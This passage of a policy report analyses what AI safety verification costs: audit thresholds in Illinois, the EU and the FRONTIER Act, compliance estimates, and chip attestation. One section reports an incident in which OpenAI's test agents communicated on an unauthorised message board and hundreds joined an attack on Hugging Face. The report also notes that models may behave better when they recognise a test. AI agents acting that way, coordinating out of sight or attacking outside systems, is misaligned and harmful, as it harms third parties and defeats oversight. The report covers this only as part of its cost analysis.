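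| Mid-sized AI company | $1 billion | $4 billion | Annual audit | Annual audit |
| Market leader | $40 billion | $60 billion | Annual audit | Annual audit and a licensed IVO |

The start-up in the first row is the kind of company most likely to challenge the leaders, and the FRONTIER Act would remove the protection it has in Illinois. That may well be right on safety grounds, since $2 billion of spending could produce a very dangerous model even if no one has paid to use it. The bill partly offsets the loss of protection by reserving its most thorough check for the leaders. A start-up with $2 billion to spend can also afford an audit far more easily than its sales suggest, so revenue is a poor guide to which developers need protection from the fee.

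### Europe regulates mostly by use

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI in uses it classes as high-risk. When AI is a safety component of a product such as a medical device or a lift, or is itself such a product, the developer follows that product's approval procedure, which often involves a notified body (a private certifier authorised by a government). Systems that identify people from biometric data also need a notified body, unless the developer has fully applied recognised technical standards. For most other high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and education, developers assess their own systems.

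These rules do not depend on the developer's size. A company with ten employees that makes diagnostic software may need an outside assessor, while the developer of the most capable general-purpose model does not need one for that model. European law therefore already exposes small companies to the verification burden that American thresholds try to spare them, though mainly in industries where product certification existed long before AI.

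Providers of general-purpose models have had a separate list of duties since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-weight models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must also test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure it against theft. The act does not require an outside audit of these models. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commit to using independent evaluators in many cases, but signing is voluntary.

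The European compute threshold is a tenth of the American one and has no revenue test. On the same assumptions as before, a training run at that threshold, 10^25 operations, costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. A provider can argue that its model is not dangerous despite the compute used to train it, but it has to make that case to the European Commission.

The EU AI Act also gives small and medium-sized companies (fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets) simpler paperwork, lower ceilings on fines and reduced assessment fees. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, extends several of these concessions to "small mid-caps", companies with up to about 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. It also delays most high-risk duties for firms of every size, from August 2026 to December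 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The concessions ease the rules gradually as firms get smaller, whereas a company that crosses the Illinois threshold goes from no audit to a full one.

### What the threshold should measure

Revenue is easy to check, because companies already keep accounts, and it roughly tracks what a company can afford. But it is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A laboratory with no revenue could train the world's most capable model and be exempt from every American rule in the table that requires an audit. Even the FRONTIER Act's lower tier requires $50 million in revenue as well as $1 billion in spending.

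Training compute is closer to the source of the risk, since more compute generally produces a more capable model. A developer also knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. But a fixed number of operations gets cheaper as chips improve. If the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every two years, then

cost of reaching the line after t years = $140 million × 2^(−t/2)

The next table applies this to eight imaginary developers that can spend $1 billion, $400 million, $150 million, $90 million, $50 million, $25 million, $12 million and $6 million on a training run.

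| Year | Cost of a run at 10^26 operations | Developers that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $140 million | 3 |
| 2028 | $70 million | 4 |
| 2030 | $35 million | 5 |
| 2032 | $17.5 million | 6 |

By 2032, twice as many developers can reach the threshold, although none of their budgets has grown. The three newcomers are the smaller ones, and their models are further behind the state of the art than a model of the same size was in 2026. Illinois's revenue test would exempt most of them from the audit, but they would still have to file transparency and incident reports. The European threshold has no revenue test, and by 2032 reaching it would cost less than $2 million.

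A fixed threshold can also become too high. Better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with less compute, so a model with dangerous abilities might eventually need far fewer than 10^26 operations. The threshold would then cover harmless models from small companies and miss some dangerous ones.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with one of these errors. It requires the regulator to review the thresholds at least every two years, considering inflation, training costs and efficiency gains in hardware and algorithms. The regulator may only raise them. This gives small developers some protection against crossing a threshold just because computing gets cheaper, and investors know that the regulator can't lower the thresholds on its own. But if someone could build a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, Congress would have to pass another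 law to cover it. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower its compute threshold.

A capability trigger avoids both problems by applying to any model that testing shows has dangerous skills, such as planning a cyberattack. Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed a California bill in 2024, saying it imposed strict standards on large models without adequately considering whether they were used in risky settings. Xinhua reports that OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Such requirements would cover a small company with a dangerous model and exempt a large one whose models are harmless.

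Under a capability trigger, a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the rule applies to it. If developers must pay for their own tests, every small company that might be covered bears the cost, even if it turns out to be exempt. A sensible compromise would use compute as a cheap first filter and test only the models above the threshold. If a public body paid for the first test, small developers with harmless models would lose only a little time.

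A law could instead cover whichever companies are in the lead. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which state senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December, would require independent evaluators to verify monthly reports from leading developers. Becker said it would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest but did not name them, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Cheaper computing would never add a sixth company to such a group. But a challenger that overtook the fifth laboratory would take on these duties just as its rival was released from them. Companies would also find it hard to know their rank in advance, because the leaders keep their best models private for a while.

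The compute and revenue thresholds could still change even where they are already law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California has to make as it implements SB 53.

### Do firms stay small to avoid a rule?

A size threshold protects the firms below it, but it also gives them a reason not to grow past it. The best evidence comes from France, where a firm that reaches 50 employees takes on many new duties, including setting up worker representation bodies and meeting extra requirements when it dismisses groups of staff.

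*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but in the French data it drops sharply at 50 employees, and more than twice as many firms report 49 employees as 50. Using a model in which more capable managers run larger firms, the paper estimates that the rules that apply from 50 employees would have to cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour to produce this pattern.

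In the model's estimates, the rules cost France about 3.4% of GDP if wages cannot easily fall, or 1.3% if they can. Workers lose the most and large firms lose less, while small firms gain because they avoid the duties and face weaker competition from regulated firms. So this threshold protected small businesses and did not entrench the largest firms, but it harmed the economy as a whole.

A size threshold can discourage firms from growing past it. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) linked French firms to their patents. Larger firms are generally more likely to innovate, but the share that do dips just below 50 employees, the size at which additional rules apply. When demand rose in their export markets, firms usually patented more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, presumably because a successful invention would have pushed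 them over it. In the paper's model, the rules reduce total innovation by more than 5%, mostly because firms do less research. The loss is in small improvements. Firms attempting a major breakthrough hardly react, because success would carry them far past 50 employees anyway.

Some of the clustering may be due to misreporting. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) argued that some French firms under-report their workforce to stay at 49 employees. A firm that misreports its size avoids the rules without giving up growth, so the economic damage would be smaller than the clustering suggests. An AI company would find it harder to hide $50 million of revenue from its investors and the tax authorities.

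### Would an AI company stop at $500 million?

Crossing the line is worthwhile if the profit on the extra sales exceeds the cost of compliance:

extra revenue needed = annual compliance cost ÷ profit margin

Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar it earns. It needs $25 million more revenue to cover that cost, so only a company that expected its revenue to settle between $500 million and $525 million would have a reason to stop growing at $500 million. A company whose revenue doubles every year passes through that range in about 26 days. If compliance cost $50 million, the range would extend to $750 million, and passing through it would take the same company about seven months.

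Leading AI companies have grown much faster than that. At Anthropic's growth rate in the first eight months of 2026, a company would go from $400 million to $600 million in under two months. Investors in a young AI company mostly pay for growth, and they would be unlikely to accept a year without it to save the cost of an audit. These companies are more like the French firms aiming for a breakthrough than those making small improvements.

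The companies most likely to hold back are slower and steadier, such as a specialist with $480 million in sales that trains one large model for banks. But such a company need not turn customers away, because it can avoid the audit by staying below either threshold, and the compute threshold is easier to stay below. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05. By that estimate, a developer that had planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could stop just short of 10^26 and accept an error about 1% higher.

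If developers respond to these laws as French firms did, researchers should look for a cluster of models just below 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act makes it harder to stay below that threshold, because its definition adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes to that of the original training run. A developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations could use only 10^24 more to improve its model before reaching the threshold.

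### Do duties on the largest firms help their challengers?

An audit rule that covers only the leading developers helps challengers to the extent that it slows the leaders down or makes them charge more. An annual audit does little of either. Its fee is fixed and tiny compared with a leader's revenue. The Illinois audit reviews a company's compliance over time, and no model has to wait for it before release. Exempting challengers saves them the cost of an audit but gives them no noticeable advantage over the leaders.

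Emergency powers could have a much larger effect. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a final order restricting, for 90 days at a time, a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The best open-weight model lags the frontier by roughly 90 days, so one order against a leader could let followers close most of the gap. But this power covers all frontier developers, including start-ups that are too small to require an audit and have the least cash to survive a delay.

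An exemption can also leave a small developer without an audit report that customers want. Once the largest developers publish audit reports every year, a hospital or bank may start asking every supplier for one. The small developer can still buy an audit voluntarily once it has enough customers to cover the fee, unless the few qualified auditors are busy with companies legally required to hire them.

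Verification is hardest for a challenger when it outgrows its exemption. In Illinois, the audit requirement applies 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, and Cooley warns that audit-ready governance structures "can take a long time to design and launch". By then the leaders, having prepared since at least 2026, will have several years of practice and established relationships with auditors. A sensible company would start preparing at perhaps $300 million in revenue, so it would bear part of the cost while still exempt.

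The start-up could also sell itself to a larger company. A leading developer that already has an annual audit can add the start-up's models at little extra cost, whereas the start-up would have to build its own compliance system from scratch. The saving is probably too small to decide a multibillion-dollar sale, but it favours the buyers that competition authorities worry about most. Giving companies that cross the threshold independently a longer transition and a lighter first audit would remove much of that advantage and still bring them under the full rule within a year or two.

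## What does verification cost a developer?

Besides the auditor's fee, a developer has to pay its own staff for verification work and get its records in order. For a company that trains frontier models, the total is small compared with the cost of training. The burden can be much heavier for a small company that sells one product in a regulated industry.

### The parts of the bill

| Part of the cost | What it pays for | What makes it grow |
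|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fee | Specialists who test models and read records | Depth of the audit; number of systems |
| Staff time | Engineers, lawyers and managers who prepare documents and answer questions | Number of systems; gaps in the records |
| Computing for tests | Running the model many times and analysing the results | Number and length of tests |
| Secure access | Supervised rooms, monitored laptops, isolated test environments | Mostly a one-off cost |
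| Delay | Sales lost while a finished model waits | Sales |
| Repeat checks | New reviews after model changes or for other governments | Releases per year; number of governments |

Most of these costs depend on how many systems a developer has and how closely the auditor examines them. The largest developers pay more in total because they run more systems, but their costs grow more slowly than their revenue. Continuous monitoring is a partial exception, since its cost rises with use if the auditor checks a fixed share of the traffic.

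Brundage and colleagues estimate that a light audit (AAL-1) would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. No one can check these figures against a market price until more developers buy such audits.

Staff time can cost as much as the audit fee. Suppose an audit takes half the working time of eight people for six months, and each costs the company $400,000 a year. The developer then spends $800,000 on its own staff, more than the top estimate for a light audit. Those eight people are a fifth of a 40-person start-up, which would have to slow work on its next model to free them. A company with thousands of employees can have a permanent compliance team.

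Auditors may need to see model weights, training data and security plans that a competitor or a foreign government would like to steal. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and use test environments where the developer can't watch or influence the tests. A developer can reuse such an environment in later audits, so most of the expense of these arrangements comes before the first audit.

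In dollars, delay can be the largest cost of verification for the leading developers. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to raise sales by 5%, each week of waiting costs it about $48 million in sales. The Illinois audit avoids this cost because it does not hold up releases, but a stricter system might impose it. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that frontier models undergo outside testing and that the government block those that fail, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). If such testing delayed a release by two weeks, it would cost the company in this example far more than any audit fee.

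### Paying again for each model and each government

A rough formula for the yearly cost of repeated checks is

annual cost = company review + (releases × cost per release) + (extra governments × cost of adapting the report)

Suppose the company review costs $1 million, each release review $300,000, and each adapted report $150,000. A developer with four releases and adapted reports for two extra governments pays $2.5 million. With ten releases, it pays $4.3 million. Frequent releases therefore add more to the cost than extra governments do, provided that those governments accept much the same report.

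Auditors can limit the repetition by checking each part of a company only as often as it changes. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of the model's everyday behaviour. A small update would then require far less work than a new audit.

Lawyers disagree about how much the different state laws will add to a developer's costs. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state rules. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created one national standard. Crowell & Moring's view is probably more accurate for documents, because a developer can reuse most of a safety framework written for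 one state in the other two. Only Illinois requires an audit, so developers do not yet have to pay for a separate one in each state.

That could change if more governments require audits and each insists on its own auditor. Six separate audits at $1 million each would cost $6 million. If all six governments accepted one audit, with five adapted reports at $150,000 each, the total would be $1.75 million. The saving would matter most to a developer that has just become large enough to need an audit.

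Standards can also change between audits. The version of California's SB 813 that the committee considered in July 2026 had two levels, one for meeting the law and one for substantially exceeding it, and called for a review of the standards at least once a year. Each revision could force a company to rewrite procedures that had passed the year before.

### A $400,000 computing bill

The best-documented cost of a real investigation comes from a hacking incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cyberattack tasks when about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from the non-profit evaluator METR and one from the research group Redwood Research.

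METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the three investigators used about $400,000 in OpenAI model credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR took no payment. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

The investigators used nearly all of this computing to read. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people could not read all of that in six days, so they had AI agents do most of it. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute during the investigation.

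Three investigators spent six days on site, or at most 18 working days in total, so the computing cost at least $22,000 per working day. The computing alone cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues expected for an entire light audit. Their estimate could still be right, because an inquiry into an attack by hundreds of agents involves far more reading than a routine check of whether a company followed its own procedures. But the comparison suggests that computing could become one of the largest items in a serious audit.

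TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) treats the figure as evidence on whether developers can afford verification. OpenAI clearly could, since $400,000 was about five minutes of sales at its August 2026 revenue. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than that to provide, because it runs the models itself. A small developer without a strong model of its own would have to buy the same computing at the market price, quite possibly from a competitor.

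A more thorough inquiry would have cost more. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigation covered only seven agreed questions and that the investigators could not query the main model involved. According to TNW, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, said that flawed tools were supplementing "completely inadequate human time". Five investigators working 60 days each at $1,500 a day would have added $450,000, roughly doubling the bill.

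### The European estimates and the fight over them

The most quoted estimates of AI compliance costs date from 2021, three years before the EU AI Act became law. They concern a different kind of company, one that makes high-risk systems such as software for hiring or credit scoring. The European Commission commissioned them from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone.

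Their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) used the Standard Cost Model, a common way to estimate the cost of paperwork. For each task that a rule adds, the method works out

cost = hours × hourly wage × times per year

A report that takes 40 staff hours at €60 an hour, twice a year, would cost €4,800 a year. Calculating costs from staff hours works well for routine tasks, for which officials have tables of typical times, but less well for delay, because a company waiting for a certificate may lose sales without spending any extra staff hours.

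The study estimated the cost of compliance at up to 17% of the cost of a high-risk AI system. It also estimated that a quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests its products, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain.

Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposed law, used these figures to reach a much larger total. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20% and that a small or mid-sized company using a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

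CEPS objected that Mueller had applied the 17% to all AI spending. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the study assumed that only about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. That assumption alone would cut €31 billion to about €3 billion. The 17% also applied only to companies that met none of the law's requirements, and most already met some, such as testing their systems for accuracy.

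CEPS has much the better argument about the total, but the dispute over the €400,000 is less one-sided. CEPS thinks Mueller added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance, which gives €401,400. It says only a company without a quality system would pay all of that. A Commission official called the figure false, according to Tech Monitor. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defends counting the quality system, while Commission staff call this misleading because most companies making AI systems already have one.

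That reply lowers the estimate for Europe as a whole but strengthens the concern about smaller competitors. An established medical device maker already has a quality system and can extend it to a new AI product at modest cost. A start-up launching its first product often has no such system. For that start-up, €400,000 is a plausible upper estimate of its first-year cost, though it is far too high for a typical company.

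The outside assessment is a small part of the cost of verification. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well language models can judge compliance with the AI Act, cites estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 for assessing one system. Setting up the quality system costs at least 25 times as much. Free templates and guidance for building a quality system could therefore save a new company far more than a subsidy for the assessor's fee would.

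Companies seem to have expected the costs to be uneven. In a consultation before the law, the Commission asked about a voluntary label for trustworthy AI. At least eleven business associations and three small companies were sceptical, either because of the likely cost or because they doubted it would work, while at least four large companies leaned in favour. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a large company can more easily turn a certificate into an advantage.

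Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, still repeat the disputed 17% and €400,000 without saying that both figures assume a company starting from nothing. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece against the law, gives even higher figures for a company with 50 workers: €320,000 to €600,000 initially, then up to €150,000 a year. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, criticised both the Commission's analysis and Mueller's. All the numbers from 2021 are probably best treated as rough guesses about a draft law.

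The European Commission's more recent *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimates that its proposed amendments to the AI Act could save businesses and public bodies €297 million to €433 million. It also accepts that compliance weighs disproportionately on smaller companies, and warns that missing technical standards could raise costs significantly. A company without a standard to follow has to work out for itself what the law requires, which is another cost that hardly depends on its sales.

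The Commission published no full impact assessment with the proposal, saying the changes were technical. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, and argues that other effects could outweigh the savings. Even an accurate estimate of what the amendments would save would give little idea of what the remaining rules cost a single company.

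### Is $5 million a lot?

Suppose verification costs $5 million a year, including the fee, staff time and everything else except delay. That figure is deliberately high for a company with only one or two models. How large it seems depends on what it is compared with.

| Compared with | Amount | $5 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue of a market leader | $50 billion | 0.01% |
| Annual revenue at the Illinois threshold | $500 million | 1% |
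| Annual revenue of a young start-up | $5 million | 100% |
| Training GPT-3 | $2.1 million | 238% |
| Training GPT-4 | $41 million | 12% |
| Training a model with 10^26 operations | $100–140 million | 3.6–5% |
| The most expensive training run so far | About $400 million | About 1.2% |

The costs of GPT-3 and GPT-4 are Epoch AI estimates cited in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The lower figure for 10^26 operations comes from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), and the higher one from the calculation earlier in the report. The last row assumes ten times the cost of GPT-4.

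A start-up with $5 million in annual revenue that trains a $140 million model spends 28 times its revenue on a single run, and investors who can pay for that can probably pay for the audit too. The audit takes a share of revenue ten thousand times larger for the start-up than for the leader, but a 100% share is a real hardship only for a company whose other costs are also small, and such a company would not be training a frontier model.

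Illinois would exempt the start-up anyway. The burden there would be heaviest for a company right at the revenue threshold, which would spend 1% of its revenue on verification. With a 20% profit margin, that would be 5% of its profit, enough for its owners to notice.

The fines for breaking the Illinois law are no larger than such an audit bill. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, gives the maximum penalty in Illinois as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that cared only about money might find a single fine cheaper than an AAL-2 audit. It could also lose customers over a public violation, and several violations could bring several fines. But penalties this low are unlikely to make a company buy a much more expensive audit than it wanted.

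A small company in one of Europe's regulated industries, with €2 million in revenue and a need for its first quality system, would spend 10% to 17% of a year's revenue setting the system up and almost 4% a year maintaining it. That is a far heavier burden relative to revenue than any frontier developer faces in Illinois, although the small company's model may be much less capable.

How governments divide the cost of verification can matter as much as the total. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied audits in nine industries and concluded that public bodies in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. The paper recommends paying for these audits partly from public budgets and partly from industry fees.

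Suppose such a body has 200 staff at $250,000 each, or $50 million a year, and eight developers with combined revenue of $250 billion pay for all of it. An equal split would cost each developer $6.25 million. A levy proportional to revenue would be 0.02%, so a developer with $500 million in sales would pay $100,000 and one with $50 billion would pay $10 million. The levy would remove nearly all of the leaders' advantage in fees, but each developer would still pay its own staff costs.

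### Will AI make audits cheaper?

AI has already made some checks cheap. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faults in benchmarks, the sets of test questions that developers use to measure their models. Checking one task cost about 60 cents on average. A benchmark with 500 tasks would cost $200 to $400, which an auditor deciding which test results to trust can easily afford.

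Realistic tests of AI models cost more than basic ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so researchers try to make tests look like ordinary use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that one automated test conversation with Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another, costs $0.80 to $1.50. A more realistic version costs $19 to $34, about 23 times as much. At those prices, a thousand basic conversations cost around $1,000 and a thousand realistic ones around $27,000.

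Even the higher figure is small compared with an auditor's fee. But as models improve, auditors may soon need tests that run for days, involve hundreds of agents and produce as much text as the Hugging Face incident. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce costs, but warn that as the stakes rise, auditors may need to spend so much more on computing that the savings disappear.

Marino and Lane argue that developers will have to automate compliance. They imagine an "Inspector" program that continuously checks an AI system against the law and a "Mechanic" program that fixes any violations the Inspector finds. They think human assessors could not keep up because the system would change before they finished checking it. They expect automation to lower compliance costs and make markets easier to enter.

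Their own list of requirements shows that much expensive work would remain. For each law, the Inspector needs complete, current information about every part of the system that the law covers, and verifying outside suppliers' information without seeing it directly is an open problem. A developer with orderly records could connect such a program fairly quickly, but a start-up with scattered records would first have to do much of the work that makes compliance expensive today.

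AI reviewers also make mistakes that people have to catch. METR's agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to understand, and made errors that the investigators took some time to notice. An auditor who signs a legal opinion is still responsible for the software's mistakes, so human checking will probably become a larger share of the cost as the software gets cheaper.

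A developer may be able to reduce the cost of verification by letting auditors see more. Goyal and colleagues measured this trade-off by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying how much of a model's internals the auditors could see, how many queries they could make, and how large they were. More queries and larger auditors helped most in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive in catching a developer that swapped a model's real answers for others. Some access helped a great deal in detecting lies by language models, but more of it soon stopped helping.

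A secretive developer could sometimes pay for extra testing instead of opening its model, and a developer short of money could open its model to avoid paying for that testing. The experiments didn't measure how much either option would cost. The auditor models had at most 200,000 parameters, and two of the three tasks used small models built for the experiments.

The leading developers will probably pay more for verification in total, because auditors will use cheaper tools to examine more. A smaller developer could benefit more from the falling price, since automated tests and a short human review might satisfy a law that requires only a light audit. If the law instead requires every auditor to use the best methods available, the smaller developer will have to pay for the same realistic tests, and the same people to check them, as the largest.

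## Does compute attestation favour owners of the newest chips and largest clouds?

Attestation favours owners of the newest chips if a rule accepts no other proof, because older chips lack some of the features it needs or slow down more when using them. Its effect on small developers is more mixed. They can rent attested machines by the hour, so their cost grows with use, whereas an audit fee varies little with sales. Anyone who relies on attestation also depends on the chipmaker, whose keys determine which machines pass. Microsoft has had similar power over PCs for years, as Google has over phones, and rival operating systems have fared much better on PCs than on phones.

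### From the chip to the verifier

A chip attests by signing a fingerprint of its software with its built-in secret key. The verifier can trust that key because the chipmaker has used its own master key, the root key, to sign a certificate for the chip. The fingerprint, or measurement, is a hash, a number that comes out completely different if a single character of the software changes. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, and many designs chain the hashes together:

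new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

The final value therefore depends on every component and on the order in which the machine loaded them. The verifier checks that value and the chip's signature. It also checks that the maker signed the chip's certificate with its root key and has not revoked it.

Nvidia runs services for each of these checks on its own chips. Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence software, which monitors large groups of chips, sends signed measurements to Nvidia's verifier every day or on demand and gets back a pass or fail. The program that collects the data is open source, so a chip's owner can see what it sends.

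### Location, workloads and models

Passing attestation means that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its basic software, but most uses of attestation in AI policy need proof of more than that.

| Claim to prove | Already in use | Prototype | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a chip is | Fleet Intelligence | | Compulsory checks on exported chips |
| What program ran | Confidential computing on recent Nvidia chips | | Signed records of whole training runs |
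| That users get the audited model | | An attested audit of a small Llama model | Compulsory attestation for AI services |

Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a quick reply puts a limit on the distance:

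greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply takes 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km from the server that contacted it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. At the same signal speed, that accuracy would require a round trip of about a third of a millisecond, and therefore a trusted server close by. Operators can prove the location of a data centre near a major internet hub more precisely than that of one in a remote region. But even a rough estimate can distinguish Malaysia from China.

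To prove which program ran, the operator runs it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot see inside. The signed report then covers the program as well as the hardware. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers this on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, its three most recent generations, oldest first.

A record of everything a company's chips did for months would be much harder to produce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines a scheme in which a developer would declare whether each job was training or ordinary use and where the model and data sat in memory, and trusted system software would check the declaration. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding up signed receipts for every job until they account for a data centre's full capacity. A developer could then prove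 that it had not trained a model above a legal threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented prototype for proving that users get an audited model. The developer sends its encrypted model, and the auditor its encrypted test questions, to a sealed environment, which runs the tests and publishes a signed result containing hashes of the model and the test. Later, a customer's request goes to another sealed environment, which starts only if the loaded model has the same hash. Neither the developer nor the auditor reveals its secrets to the other, and the customer gets proof that the answer came from the model that received the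 published score.

Large AI services don't yet offer customers this kind of proof. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents any confidential service for running its models, and Google's and Amazon's cloud services have some of the parts but don't extend them to the models customers call. *Beyond Training* estimates that developers could comply with a mandate within two to three years by adapting existing technology.

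### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is closest to requiring location checks. The Chip Security Act would apply only to advanced chips that leave the United States, so a developer using American data centres would have no new duties. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has illegally diverted a chip (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Secretary could choose among several methods, including inspections, company statements and location signals from the chip.

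In early December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

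The sales ban would matter far more than any location check for Chinese developers, who make some of the strongest open-weight models, because they would lose access to the chips even if they could prove where the chips were. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objections to the package in July.

For small clouds outside China, the choice between inspections and attestation matters more. If an inspection costs $50,000 per site, a cloud with 500 chips on one site pays $100 per chip, while one with 50,000 chips pays $1. If the chipmaker supplies free software that signals a chip's location, clouds avoid this fixed cost. Small clouds might therefore prefer attestation to the inspections that critics of technical tracking often suggest.

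The chip industry initially resisted the tracking requirements, which the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By late November, Nvidia was expanding its own tracking. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts this with the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

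The act calls for techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, and Nvidia has a working tool on more than 100,000 chips. A smaller chipmaker without such a tool would have to build one or ask its customers to accept inspections. This resembles Salop and Scheffman's case of a standard that the leading firm already meets.

### Older chips and rival chips

The overhead of attestation depends heavily on the age of the chip. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work on the same Blackwell machine with protection on and off. When the system was configured correctly, protection reduced the speed of answering requests by a low single-digit percentage. Nvidia also reports minimal slowdown in tests of a large Qwen model on newer Blackwell chips.

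Confidential mode adds work when a model is trained on several older chips. The chips divide the training data and repeatedly exchange gradients, the corrections each chip has calculated for the model. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), a study of Hopper chips, explains that the system must encrypt, decrypt and authenticate these gradients before combining them. Nvidia's newest system extends protection to a whole rack of 72 Rubin chips and the links between them. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to do so.

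If protection slows a new cluster by 3% and an old one by 20%, the same job takes about 3% more machine time on the new cluster and 25% more on the old one. The 20% figure is only an assumption, but a gap of that size would matter to a small cloud provider that competes mainly on price.

Older chips lack some features. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips, but it attests only Blackwell and Rubin chips. Hopper owners can still produce some kinds of evidence through Nvidia's separate confidential computing service, but a regulator that accepted only a Fleet Intelligence pass as proof would exclude Hopper owners.

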